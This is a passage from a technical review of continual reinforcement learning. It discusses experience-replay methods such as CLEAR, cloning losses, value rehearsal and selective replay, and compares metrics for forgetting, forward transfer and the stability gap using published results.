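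Rehearsal is more complicated in reinforcement learning because a stored step of experience shows what followed an action that an older policy chose, whereas an image's label stays correct however much the network changes. *On-policy* algorithms such as PPO improve the current policy using its own recent actions, then discard that experience. *Off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC) can learn from actions that a different policy chose, so they usually keep a replay buffer anyway.

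In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference affects forgetting. Their agents learned to park a simulated car in perpendicular spaces, then in spaces at 25° and 50°, and finally in parallel spaces, with 500,000 steps on each. PPO and Drama, which trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment, both lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking as soon as the task changed. SAC kept that skill until about step 1.25 million.

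SAC's buffer held a million steps and discarded the oldest first. At step 1 million, half of the stored steps came from perpendicular parking. That share fell to a quarter by step 1.25 million and to zero at 1.5 million. SAC had no other protection against forgetting, so the buffer only postponed it.

The network could learn all four skills together. When Nolle and colleagues picked a task at random for each episode, all three algorithms did about as well on every task as when they trained on it alone. Each task supplied about a quarter of the experience in those runs, and reservoir sampling would have given each task the same share of SAC's buffer by the end of the sequence. They also added EWC to PPO, which can't easily use old experience. Without EWC, the success rate on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.90 between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence. With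 the best EWC settings they tried, it fell by 0.76.

### How CLEAR learns from outdated actions

*Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEAR (Continual Learning with Experience And Replay), which combines on-policy learning from new experience with off-policy learning from old experience. The method uses reservoir sampling and needs no task labels. It is unrelated to the image-recognition benchmark of the same name.

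CLEAR corrects for outdated actions by comparing two probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the policy that chose the stored action $a_t$, $\pi_\theta$ the current policy, and $h_t$ the network's internal state at that step. The experience gets the weight

$$\rho_t = \min\Big(\bar\rho,\; \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)}\Big)$$

If the old policy chose the action with probability 0.8 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.2, the experience counts for a quarter. The cap $\bar\rho$ stops a few actions from dominating when they used to be rare and are now common. The method, called V-Trace, then corrects the value estimate over the next *n* steps:

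$$v_s = V(h_s) + \sum_{t=s}^{s+n-1}\gamma^{t-s}\,(c_s\cdots c_{t-1})\,\rho_t\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)\big]$$

Each $c_i$ is the same ratio with its own cap. If the current policy is now unlikely to repeat the old actions, the product of these ratios becomes very small and later steps have little effect.

CLEAR also tries to keep the policies from drifting apart. On stored experience only, it adds two *cloning* losses that penalise the network for departing from its earlier outputs:

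$$L_{\text{policy}} = \sum_a \mu(a\mid h)\log\frac{\mu(a\mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid h)}, \qquad L_{\text{value}} = \big(V_\theta(h) - V_{\text{old}}(h)\big)^2$$

Rolnick and colleagues trained agents on three tasks in a 3D environment, cycling through them repeatedly. Each score below is an agent's result on one task, averaged over all of training.

| Training | Explore | Collect | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
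| Separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| In sequence, no rehearsal | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, half old data | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR, only old data | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

Rehearsal closed most of the gap between sequential training and training on all tasks at once, and most of that gain remained without cloning. In a run of 900 million frames, a buffer of 5 million frames did almost as well as one of 450 million, though it allowed a little forgetting.

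"Experience Replay for Continual Learning" tested whether rehearsal slowed new learning by inserting a fourth task at different points in the sequence. CLEAR learned the task equally well whether it came early or late. An agent that trained only on its replay buffer did worse the later the task appeared, because the new task then made up less of the buffer.

These scores favour retention more than average lifetime reward would, because they include tests of each task while the agent was training on another. Forgetting the tested task at that point didn't reduce the reward the agent actually earned. Even so, in a separate test on Atari games, an agent with no protection against forgetting did forget badly, but it relearned so quickly that it scored higher than EWC on some games.

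### Copying old behaviour or reusing old data

CLEAR both learns from stored rewards and copies stored behaviour. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches using SAC on CW10, the sequence of ten robot tasks also used to test 3RL. SAC has an actor network for the policy and a critic network for the value function.

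One agent, with "perfect memory", kept all its past experience in the buffer and trained on it in the usual way. Another kept only 10,000 situations from each task's million steps, along with the actor's outputs for them at the end of that task. While learning later tasks, it was penalized whenever its actor's outputs for those situations differed from the stored ones.

Forgetting here is the drop in success from the end of training on a task to the end of the sequence. Forward transfer compares the area under the learning curve with that of an agent trained from scratch:

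$$FT_i = \frac{\text{AUC}_i - \text{AUC}_i^{\text{scratch}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_i^{\text{scratch}}}$$

| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Perfect memory | 0.27 | 0.03 | -1.13 |
| Cloning the actor | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

The agent with perfect memory hardly forgot anything, but mainly because it had learned so little. Its average success right after training on a task was only 0.30, compared with 0.86 for the cloning agent. Old data helped much less here than in the parking study. The two studies differ in their tasks and in how much old data they kept, so we can't tell why from this comparison.

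Cloning the critic as well brought no benefit. Weak penalties made little difference, and stronger ones reduced final success from 0.82 to as low as 0.48. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that bias is especially harmful to a critic because a critic learns partly from its own estimates. CLEAR also clones its value function, but Rolnick and colleagues only tested removing both cloning losses together, so we can't tell from their results whether cloning the value function helped.

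Retained skills also helped the agent explore. At the start of each task, Wołczyk and colleagues had it try all its old policies and gather its first data with the best one. When they ran the ten tasks twice over, this raised the cloning agent's forward transfer from 0.36 to 0.54. Forward transfer barely changed for the agent without rehearsal (0.20 to 0.21), presumably because its old policies no longer worked.

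### Refreshing old value estimates

Some agents have no actor to clone. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns only values and picks the action with the highest one. Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget the Critic*, tested whether such an agent can rehearse its values. The basic version stores states and actions with their Q-values at the end of each task, then penalises later changes:

$$L_{\text{rehearse}} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Q_\theta(s_i,a_i) - Q_i^{\text{stored}}\big)^2$$

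A stored value may be wrong because the agent had not finished learning when it stored it. The penalty then discourages the network from correcting the mistake. Poole and colleagues changed their agent so that it collects rehearsal data throughout each task, starts rehearsing immediately, and regularly recalculates the stored values for the task it is currently learning.

The agents trained on three sequences of five related tasks, cycling through each sequence four times. In one sequence, the agent had to reach a staircase in a room that could be dark or contain monsters or traps. The table shows average return over all of training.

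| Agent | Plain room | Dark | Monsters | Traps | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no rehearsal | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Basic value rehearsal | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| With refreshed values only | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| With continuous collection only | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| With all three changes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

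Basic rehearsal was unreliable. Some runs did well, but others failed to learn the first task and then struggled with similar tasks in later cycles. Continuous collection alone made the results worse, probably because it added early, inaccurate values that the agent never corrected. The full method had the highest average return on nearly every task in all three sequences.

The cycles helped here because the agent could correct its stored values for a task each time that task returned. If a task never came back, its values would stay as they were at the end of training. Refreshing these values also requires task labels. Poole and colleagues did not test sequences of completely unrelated tasks.

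### Choosing what to keep

Reservoir sampling selects experiences regardless of their content. *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (Isele and Cosgun, 2018) compared it with three rules that select by content. The first keeps the most surprising experiences, those where the agent's value estimate was furthest off. The second keeps the experiences with the largest rewards or penalties, and the third spreads the stored experiences as widely as possible over the situations the agent has met. Each agent also had a small buffer of recent experience.

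On five driving tasks at road junctions, agents that stored surprising or high-reward experiences still forgot catastrophically. Random and wide-coverage sampling both prevented this, and random sampling did slightly better. Isele and Cosgun suggest that selecting by surprise fails because it favors experiences the agent has not learned. Storing only high-reward experiences also leaves out the steps that led to the reward. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) adds that keeping only the best attempts can fill a buffer with copies of one solution.

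Random sampling did less well when training was uneven. Isele and Cosgun trained an agent for 2,000 steps on right turns, then for 25,000 steps at a six-lane junction. Right turns made up only about 7% of its experience, and so about 7% of a random sample. Selecting experiences for wide coverage kept more of the right turns and preserved that skill better.

Surprise can still be useful for choosing what to *replay* from a buffer. In prioritised experience replay, which *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the chance of drawing item *i* is

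$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p_i$ is the size of the prediction error plus a small constant. If two items have priorities of 4 and 1, the agent draws the first four times as often when $\alpha = 1$, twice as often when $\alpha = 0.5$, and equally often when $\alpha = 0$. It then gives frequently drawn items less weight in the update to correct for the uneven sampling. This speeds up learning wherever the agent is still making mistakes, but it doesn't estimate whether a task will return.

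Two robot studies show why relevance needs a careful definition. In *RECALL* (2026), rehearsing only data relevant to the tasks the robot was currently improving gave a success rate of 83.6% on other tasks, compared with 90.0% when it rehearsed a broader set. *RIFAR* (2026) trains the robot for 500 steps, measures how much its predicted actions on stored examples of old skills have changed, and rehearses the examples with the largest changes for another 300 steps. This directs practice to skills that may be deteriorating, though *RIFAR* acknowledges that a change in actions isn't always forgetting.

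Careful selection may add less than rehearsal itself. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model that handles images and text on five tasks in turn, keeping at most 80 questions from each. Without rehearsal, its average final accuracy was 56.6%. Rehearsal raised this to 66.6% when questions were chosen at random from those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong at the end of the task. Their own rule, which chose questions where training had made correct answers much more likely and wrong ones less likely, reached 69.4%. Choosing the questions where accuracy had risen most sounds similar but reached only 63.1%, below random choice.

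### Keeping what the agent is likely to need

None of these rules estimates how likely the agent is to need an old skill again. Research on human memory offers a way to do this. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, proposed that human memory makes items available according to their *need probability*, the chance that a person will need them now. If *p* is that probability, *G* is the gain from retrieving the item and *C* is the cost of considering it, a search should stop when

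$$C > pG$$

To see what predicts need, they studied two years of *New York Times* headlines, speech to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. How often an item had appeared was a very good predictor of whether it would appear again. A word that had been in the headlines on 20 of the previous 100 days had about a 20% chance of appearing the next day.

The odds of a word reappearing also fell with the number of days *T* since its last appearance, roughly in proportion to $T^{-0.73}$. They were about a fifth of their one-day value after ten days and about 3.5% of it after 100 days. If they had kept falling by the same percentage every day, they would have been practically zero by day 100. Ebbinghaus's measurements of savings in human memory follow a curve of the same general form. Anderson and Schooler believe that memory works this way because the environment does, though they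 accept that the match could be a coincidence.

Among words that had appeared exactly twice, but not recently, those with a longer gap between the two appearances were more likely to appear again. Two mentions close together may have been about a single event that had since ended.

Reservoir sampling therefore uses one good clue, frequency, and ignores recency and spacing. A buffer that keeps only the latest experience uses recency, but if tasks return the way words do, it discards older experience too abruptly. How far back an agent should look also depends on how fast its surroundings change, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of the drifting number.

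For rehearsal, *G* is the reward that practising a skill would save if its task returned. As with the coolant leaks, a large enough *G* can justify keeping a skill that the agent rarely needs. If practising a skill means giving up 1 unit of reward, and the skill has a 1% chance of being needed, practice is worthwhile when *G* is 1,000 but not when it is 10.

For tasks that have returned often enough, an agent could estimate *p* from its own history and use a measure like *RIFAR*'s to see which skills are getting worse.

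### What rehearsal costs

If half of every batch is old data, an agent has to double its computation or learn from half as much new data at each update. Rehearsal need not slow learning much. In the study by Luo, Gao and colleagues, old questions filled up to a quarter of each batch, and average accuracy on new tasks right after training was 72.3%, compared with 73.5% without rehearsal. But learning can slow much more, as it does for the agent with perfect memory.

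When storage is limited or privacy rules forbid keeping old data, an agent can rehearse imitations of that data instead. Pan and colleagues describe methods that train a second network to generate the imitations. According to Nolle and colleagues, these methods seem to work well only for small numbers of tasks, because the generator also has limited capacity.

V-Trace can correct stored experience for a change in the agent's policy, but not for a change in the environment, such as the change in tyre friction described earlier. Rolnick and colleagues warn that if the available actions change, copying old behaviour could be harmful, and that agents may need to forget skills selectively.

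Outdated actions alone can make rehearsal worse than no rehearsal. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, trained a language model on ten kinds of reasoning puzzle in turn. Its final average was 49.9% without rehearsal and 47.5% when it rehearsed answers from an earlier version of itself. When it kept only the old questions and wrote new answers, which a program then checked, it scored 63.3%. Training on all ten kinds together gave 65.3%.

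Rehearsing with the new answers raised the final average across five sequences of tasks by 6.4 percentage points over training without rehearsal, even though it slightly increased forgetting. The agent learned each task better while training on it, which added 4.9 points, and was better prepared for later tasks, which added 2.4. The extra forgetting took away 0.9. The method requires the agent to attempt old tasks again and find out whether it succeeded, which is easy with stored puzzles and an automatic checker but may be impossible for a robot.

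## What do the standard metrics measure?

Most of the field's metrics, including final averages and forgetting scores, come from the same set of test results. Each leaves out some of the information in those results, so an agent can score very well on one metric and very poorly on another.

### The table behind the metrics

Most studies of task sequences once reported only average performance across all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing the learner on *every* task, including those still to come, each time it finishes training on one. Let $R_{i,j}$ be its score on task *j* after training stage *i*, $b_j$ its score on task *j* before any training, and *N* the number of tasks. *Average final performance* is the mean of the final scores, $R_{N,1}$ to $R_{N,N}$. *Backward transfer* is the mean of $R_{N,j} - R_{j,j}$ over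 every task but the last, the same calculation that Chen and colleagues used for forgetting. Forgetting is usually the same quantity with the sign reversed. The third metric looks at tasks the learner has not yet reached:

$$\text{zero-shot forward transfer} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}\big(R_{j-1,j} - b_j\big)$$ "Zero-shot" means that the learner attempts a task before training on it. Here is an invented case with three tasks.

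| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After stage 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| After stage 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After stage 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The average final performance, calculated from the bottom row, is 0.6. The agent's score on task 1 has dropped by 0.6 since it learned the task, and its score on task 2 by 0.2, so mean forgetting is 0.4 and backward transfer is -0.4. Just before training on each task, the agent scored 0.1 above its starting score on task 2 and 0.2 above it on task 3, so zero-shot forward transfer is 0.15.

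Researchers don't all calculate forgetting this way, so two papers' scores are comparable only if their formulas match. Some include the last task in the average, which would lower the figure here to 0.27 because the agent has had no time to forget that task. *ACCRUE* (2026), a study of continual learning in robots, averages the drop over every later stage as well as over tasks. That gives 0.5 for task 1 and 0.2 for task 2, or 0.35 overall. Pan and colleagues count any improvement on an old task as zero forgetting, so an agent that loses 0.2 on one task and gains 0.2 on another has a mean forgetting of 0.1 instead of 0.

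### Continual World and the case for forward transfer

A robot that has never used a stick to pull an object will probably fail at first, whatever else it has learned. Its earlier training may still help it learn the task faster, which a zero-shot test can't detect. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) compares whole learning curves instead. It defines forward transfer as the gain in area under the learning curve over an agent trained from scratch, divided by the largest possible gain. The later cloning experiments used the same measure. If the area is 0.7 with earlier training and 0.5 from scratch, the gain is 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, so forward transfer is 0.4.

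Dividing by the possible gain makes the same loss look larger on an easy task. An agent that falls 0.1 short of a from-scratch area of 0.5 scores -0.2, while one that falls 0.1 short of 0.9 scores -1. The score can't exceed 1 but can fall far below -1, so a few easy tasks can pull down the average.

The benchmark's main sequence, CW20, runs through the ten robot-arm tasks of CW10 twice. The agent observes the coordinates of its gripper and of nearby objects, and has a separate output layer for each task. Wołczyk and colleagues trained agents on pairs of tasks and measured how much the first helped with the second. They used these results to choose and order the tasks, aiming for a wide spread of transfer between them. They also used them to set a target of 0.46 for average forward transfer, which an agent would reach if each task in CW20 benefited as much as it would from its single most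 helpful predecessor.

The table ranks the methods by final success. PackNet gives each task a share of the network's weights, then freezes that share. MAS and VCL are related to EWC, and L2 penalizes all weight changes equally. A-GEM adjusts updates that would conflict with stored examples. This benchmark averages forgetting over all tasks, so final success plus forgetting equals the average success just after training on each task, which the third column shows.

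| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | -0.17 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | -0.52 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.49 | -0.49 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | -0.71 |
| Perfect memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | -1.34 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| No protection | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

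The unprotected agent ranks last on final success, but it learned the tasks almost as well as PackNet did and had the highest forward transfer. EWC ranks second, yet on average it learned new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch. A final average doesn't show these differences because it leaves out the time spent learning.

Wołczyk and colleagues argued that the field had focused too much on forgetting and should prioritize forward transfer. They pointed out that many methods protect old skills by restricting new learning, and that deep reinforcement learning already needs a great deal of data. They still valued memory, and considered faster learning of new tasks as good a reason to improve it as performance on old ones. In some three-task sequences, the first task prepared the agent well for the third, but training on an unhelpful task in between reduced the benefit, even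 for methods designed to prevent forgetting.

The results support the complaint about existing methods. However, Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize average performance, so a weaker EWC penalty might have given better transfer but more forgetting.

Forward transfer also fell when the agents went through the ten tasks a second time, from 0.32 to 0.08 without protection and from 0.21 to 0.17 with PackNet. This is surprising, since one would expect familiar tasks to be easier. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that the agents emptied their replay buffers at every task switch and collected their first new data by acting at random.

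### CORA and COOM

Measuring forward transfer from learning curves requires training an extra agent from scratch on every task, which roughly doubles the computation. To avoid this, *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) uses zero-shot transfer. It consists of four benchmarks: six Atari games, six Procgen games whose levels vary, 15 navigation tasks based on NetHack, and CHORES, a group of household task sequences in a simulated home. *CORA* plots the agent's score on every task throughout training. It measures forgetting as the drop from the agent's best score at the end of any earlier stage, divided by the highest return the agent reached on that task and multiplied by 10.

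On Atari, an unprotected agent had a forgetting score of 5.6, compared with 1.1 for CLEAR and 0.7 for EWC. On the NetHack tasks, CLEAR forgot less than the unprotected agent (0.9 against 2.8) but also had less zero-shot transfer (3.1 against 4.3), so which agent is better depends on the metric.

Dividing by the highest return makes games with different scoring systems comparable, but it also magnifies small changes when an agent has barely learned. If the best return is 0.02, a drop of 0.01 counts as 5, about what the unprotected agent scored on Atari. This affects CHORES, where returns were low and agents learned almost nothing after the first task of most sequences. CLEAR earned the highest returns there overall but had transfer scores as low as -8.0. Powers and colleagues caution that these metrics mean less when returns are low.

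*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents eight tasks built on the Doom game engine, such as delivering weapons, hiding from enemies and staying off lava. The agent sees only what a player would see. Some task sequences keep one goal and change the scenery, and others change the goal from task to task. Success is scaled so that 0 is the performance of a random agent and 1 is that of SAC trained until it stops improving.

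PackNet and an agent that cloned its old behaviour had the highest average performance across five sequences, at 0.74 and 0.73. Perfect memory, which did badly on Continual World, reached 0.89 on both four-task sequences. Tomilin and colleagues ran SAC through sequences of these tasks ten times and found no loss of plasticity, so the decline on Continual World's second pass isn't a general property of SAC.

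COOM's formula for average performance covers the whole of training and includes tasks the agent has not yet reached. Suppose an agent scores 1 on each of eight tasks as soon as it meets the task, never forgets one, and scores 0 on any task it has not met. It knows one task during the first stage, two during the second, and so on, so the formula gives it only 0.56. COOM reports 0.82 for PackNet on an eight-task sequence, and notes that agents achieved little on tasks they had not yet met. The published scores therefore probably come from a different average, such as one over the tasks met so far.

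### An agent that learns nothing forgets nothing

COOM includes a harder version of the eight tasks with changing goals. An unprotected agent had a forgetting score of 0.48 on the ordinary version and 0.10 on the hard one. Its average performance also dropped from 0.44 to 0.02, so the lower forgetting score reflects how little it had left to forget, not an improvement. EWC and L2 both had forgetting scores of zero on the hard tasks, with average performance of 0.07 and 0.10.

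The same thing happens in a newer paper, *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on three sequences of ten robot tasks. Its method, FAME, uses one network to learn the current task and another to store what the agent has learned so far. The paper compares FAME with other agents, including one that averages its value targets over all past tasks.

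| Agent | Final performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged value targets | 0.013 | 0.070 | -0.530 |
| PackNet | 0.491 | 0.000 | -0.194 |
| FAME, first version | 0.733 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| FAME, second version | 0.767 | 0.023 | -0.003 |

The agent with averaged targets succeeded only about 8% of the time just after training on each task, a figure found by adding its forgetting to its final performance. Yet it looks as good as the first version of FAME when the two are compared only on forgetting. Reporting success just after training would make such cases obvious.

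### Four quantities called forward transfer

According to Pan and colleagues, benchmarks now commonly report average performance, forgetting and forward transfer, the last measured from learning curves. They warn against confusing this measure with zero-shot forward transfer. They also note that the field has no standard measure of how well a method handles many tasks with limited resources.

Papers also use "forward transfer" for other quantities. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), it is the score on a task just after training on it, minus the score of a separate model trained only on that task. *ACCRUE* uses the average success rate during training on a new task. It subtracts no baseline, but afterwards compares the result with a single-task agent's.

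Suppose an agent scores 0.2 on a task before training on it, while an untrained network scores 0.1. The area under the agent's learning curve is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained from scratch, and both agents finish at 0.9.

| What "forward transfer" compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Score before training on the task, minus an untrained network's score | 0.1 |
| Area under the learning curve, as a share of the possible improvement | 0.4 |
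| Score after training, minus a separate model's score | 0 |
| Average score during training, with nothing subtracted | 0.7 |

All four correctly describe the same agent. The learning curve is the most informative for someone who cares about quick adaptation, because the agent earns its reward while it learns. The final scores don't show the benefit of adapting quickly.

Other recent studies adapt the metrics to their agents. *ARROW* (2026) rescales each return so that 0 is random performance and 1 is the performance of an agent trained on that task alone, then calculates forgetting from the rescaled scores. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) studies robot controllers built on large pretrained models, which can do some tasks before any further training. It reports final success, forgetting, zero-shot transfer, and success on tasks that never appear in the sequence. The last measure can reveal a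 loss of general ability that tests on the training tasks would miss.

### Collapses between tests

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested testing more often than once per task, so that each column of the table becomes a learning curve showing how quickly the agent learns. In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every update and unexpectedly found that performance on old tasks often collapsed when a new task began, then partly or fully recovered before the next scheduled test. They called this the *stability gap*.

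To measure it, they recorded the lowest accuracy on each old task at any time after the network had learned it, and averaged these minimums over the old tasks:

$$\text{min-ACC} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\ \min_{n > t_i} A_i(\theta_n)$$

Here *k* is the current task, $t_i$ is the update at which training on task *i* ended, and $A_i(\theta_n)$ is accuracy on task *i* after update *n*. Worst-case accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the current task, with weight $1/k$, and min-ACC, with weight $1 - 1/k$. In the three-task example, if accuracy had briefly dropped to 0.1 on task 1 and 0.4 on task 2 between tests, min-ACC would be 0.25 and worst-case accuracy about 0.47, but average final performance would still be 0.6.

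De Lange and colleagues trained a network with rehearsal on 20 tasks made from ImageNet photographs. Its average final accuracy was 32.9%, but its min-ACC was 0.5%. When they tested only once every 1,000 updates, they measured a min-ACC of 3.6% because the tests missed the lowest points. The gap between final accuracy and min-ACC grew when tasks differed more. On handwritten digits that rotated by a fixed angle from one task to the next, increasing the angle from 10° to 80° lowered final accuracy by 6.6 percentage points and min-ACC by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

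Their explanation starts from the gradients. When a new task begins, the network has usually just reached a low loss on the old ones, so rehearsed examples produce almost no gradient. The new task's gradient is large and determines the first few updates. These updates move the weights away from the old solution, and rehearsal begins to pull them back only after the loss on the rehearsed examples rises. EWC has the same weakness because its penalty depends on how far the weights have moved, so it is zero at the first update. Some of the apparent retention in a test at the end of a task is therefore relearning.

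Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (November 2026) showed in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning agents have the gap too. They made three versions of each of two simple balancing problems by transforming the numbers that describe the state, leaving the physics and rewards unchanged. The agents kept full access to all earlier tasks and drew equal amounts of experience from each. Pusch and colleagues tested them every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task, with 50 runs per algorithm. For all four algorithms, including DQN and SAC, performance on an old task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then partly or fully recovered.

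They also tested weights along a straight line between the network's weights at the end of one task and at the end of the next. For both versions of SAC, average performance on the first task stayed high along the line, even though it had dropped during training. The agent could have reached its new weights without the collapse, but gradient descent did not follow that line. For DQN and DDPG, performance dropped along the line too.

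*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) substantially reduced the temporary drop in its experiments by gradually raising the weight of new examples from zero. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) reduced the drop on image recognition by adjusting how strongly a network's units respond to their input.

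A temporary collapse reduces the agent's reward only if the agent has to do the old task before its performance recovers. But a self-driving car might need its old braking skill during the collapse, and a test the next day would not reveal the problem. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controlled the incoming data could cause such collapses on purpose.

### Perfect retention from frozen copies

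A designer can get a perfect forgetting score by saving a copy of the network after each task and using the task label to load the right copy for each test. In the three-task example, the saved copies would score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Average final performance would rise to 0.87 and forgetting would be zero, even if the network still in training had forgotten everything it learned.

This may be a sensible way to build a system, but the zero follows from the storage method and doesn't show that the network can learn without overwriting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results suggest how much such copies miss by not learning from later tasks. They trained a separate small network on each of 20 tasks with rotated digits. After one pass through the data, these networks had zero backward transfer and an average accuracy of 0.56. Their own method, GEM, uses one larger network and stored examples, and changes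 any update that would increase the loss on those examples. It reached an average accuracy of 0.86 with a backward transfer of +0.05, so training on later tasks had improved accuracy on earlier ones. Each separate network had a twentieth as many hidden units as GEM's, which probably explains part of the difference in accuracy.

PackNet does something similar inside a single network. In the robot experiments by Sun and colleagues, it forgot nothing but had lower final performance than either version of FAME. They left forgetting out of their Atari results because PackNet and progressive networks keep their old parameters and so always score zero on it.

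PackNet also needs the total number of tasks in advance to divide up the network, and it needs the identity of the current task in each test. Continual World and COOM both supply that identity. Without it, an agent that picked the wrong weights would seem to have forgotten the task.

### When tasks come back

Forward and backward transfer are clearly distinct only when each task appears once. Suppose an agent trains on A, then B, then A again. If training on B lowers its score on A, that is backward transfer to the first visit to A and forward transfer to the second. Poole and colleagues repeated their tasks in cycles, so they stopped separating the two. Their *Final Transfer* measures how much the agent's score on a task changes between the start and end of training on that task or another one. *Worst Transfer* uses the lowest score during training instead of the last one, so it also detects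 temporary collapses.

Final Transfer and Worst Transfer often give different results. In the staircase sequence, training an ordinary DQN on the room with traps gave an average Final Transfer of +0.78 but a Worst Transfer of -0.27, on a scale where 10 equals the agent's best return. In a fruit-catching game, five of the methods had positive Final Transfer and large negative Worst Transfer. Testing only at the end of each stage would have made these agents appear to improve steadily.

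Learning curves also measure something different when tasks return. An agent that remembered a task perfectly would start its second visit at full performance and get a forward transfer of 1, even if it had not become better at learning. High forward transfer on a second visit may therefore reflect retention, quick relearning or both. Continual World partly avoids this problem by giving the agent a new output layer for each repeated task, but that also prevents the agent from using everything it remembers. Comparing the first score on the second visit with the last score on the first would show how much the agent had retained, and the rest of the curve would show how quickly it recovered what it had lost.

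## How much should retention count against transfer in a score?

Suppose one agent does better than another on old tasks but learns new ones more slowly. To choose between them, a designer has to decide how much loss of old skill to accept for a given gain in learning speed. Any single score that combines retention and transfer weights one against the other, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately.

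Average final performance is an example. In their study of reasoning puzzles, Luo and colleagues used four scores for each task: before any training, just before training on that task, just after it, and at the end of the sequence. The total gain is the sum of the three steps between these scores. Over *T* tasks,

$$\text{final} - \text{initial} = \text{direct learning} + \frac{T-1}{T}\big(\text{zero-shot forward transfer} + \text{backward transfer}\big)$$

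The fraction appears because the first task has no earlier tasks to benefit from and the last has no later tasks to disturb it. A point lost to forgetting cancels one point gained through zero-shot transfer, and learning speed doesn't count toward the score.

### What each weighting assumes about the future

Averaging final scores over all past tasks suits a designer who expects to need each task equally often and considers every failure equally serious. The average also depends on what counts as one task, so if a benchmark splits driving into day and night versions, driving counts twice.

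In some scores, the balance between learning and retention depends on the number of tasks. *ACCRUE* reports a "continual AUC", which averages an agent's success while learning a task with its success on that task in every later stage. In a sequence of five tasks, learning therefore makes up one fifth of the first task's score and all of the last task's. Averaged over the sequence, learning has 46% of the weight with five tasks, 29% with ten and 18% with twenty. A longer benchmark thus gives retention more weight, although its length is no reason to value retention more.

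Average lifetime reward weights each task by how long and how often it occurs. Forgetting a task lowers the score only if the task returns, by the reward the agent then loses. The score is therefore useful only to the extent that the order and length of the tasks in the test match those the agent will face.

*Regret* is how much more reward a comparator would have earned than the agent on the same stream, so it depends on the comparator chosen. In the earlier example, where two tasks alternated, the quick learner averaged 0.50. A fixed policy that solves one task and always fails the other would also average 0.50, so the quick learner has no regret against it. A comparator that switches to the right policy at the start of every visit would average 1.0, which gives the quick learner a regret of 0.50 and the keeper 0.20. When both agents are measured against the same comparator on the same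 stream, regret ranks them in the same order as lifetime reward, but it also estimates how much each could have improved.

*Worst-case performance* is the agent's lowest score on any task. Suppose one agent scores 0.5 on each of ten tasks, and another scores 0.95 on nine and 0.4 on the tenth. The second has a much higher average (0.895 against 0.5) but a lower worst case. Worst-case performance makes sense as a score if the agent's weakest task could come up at any time and one failure would be disastrous. Otherwise, a single rare or nearly impossible task can decide the comparison.

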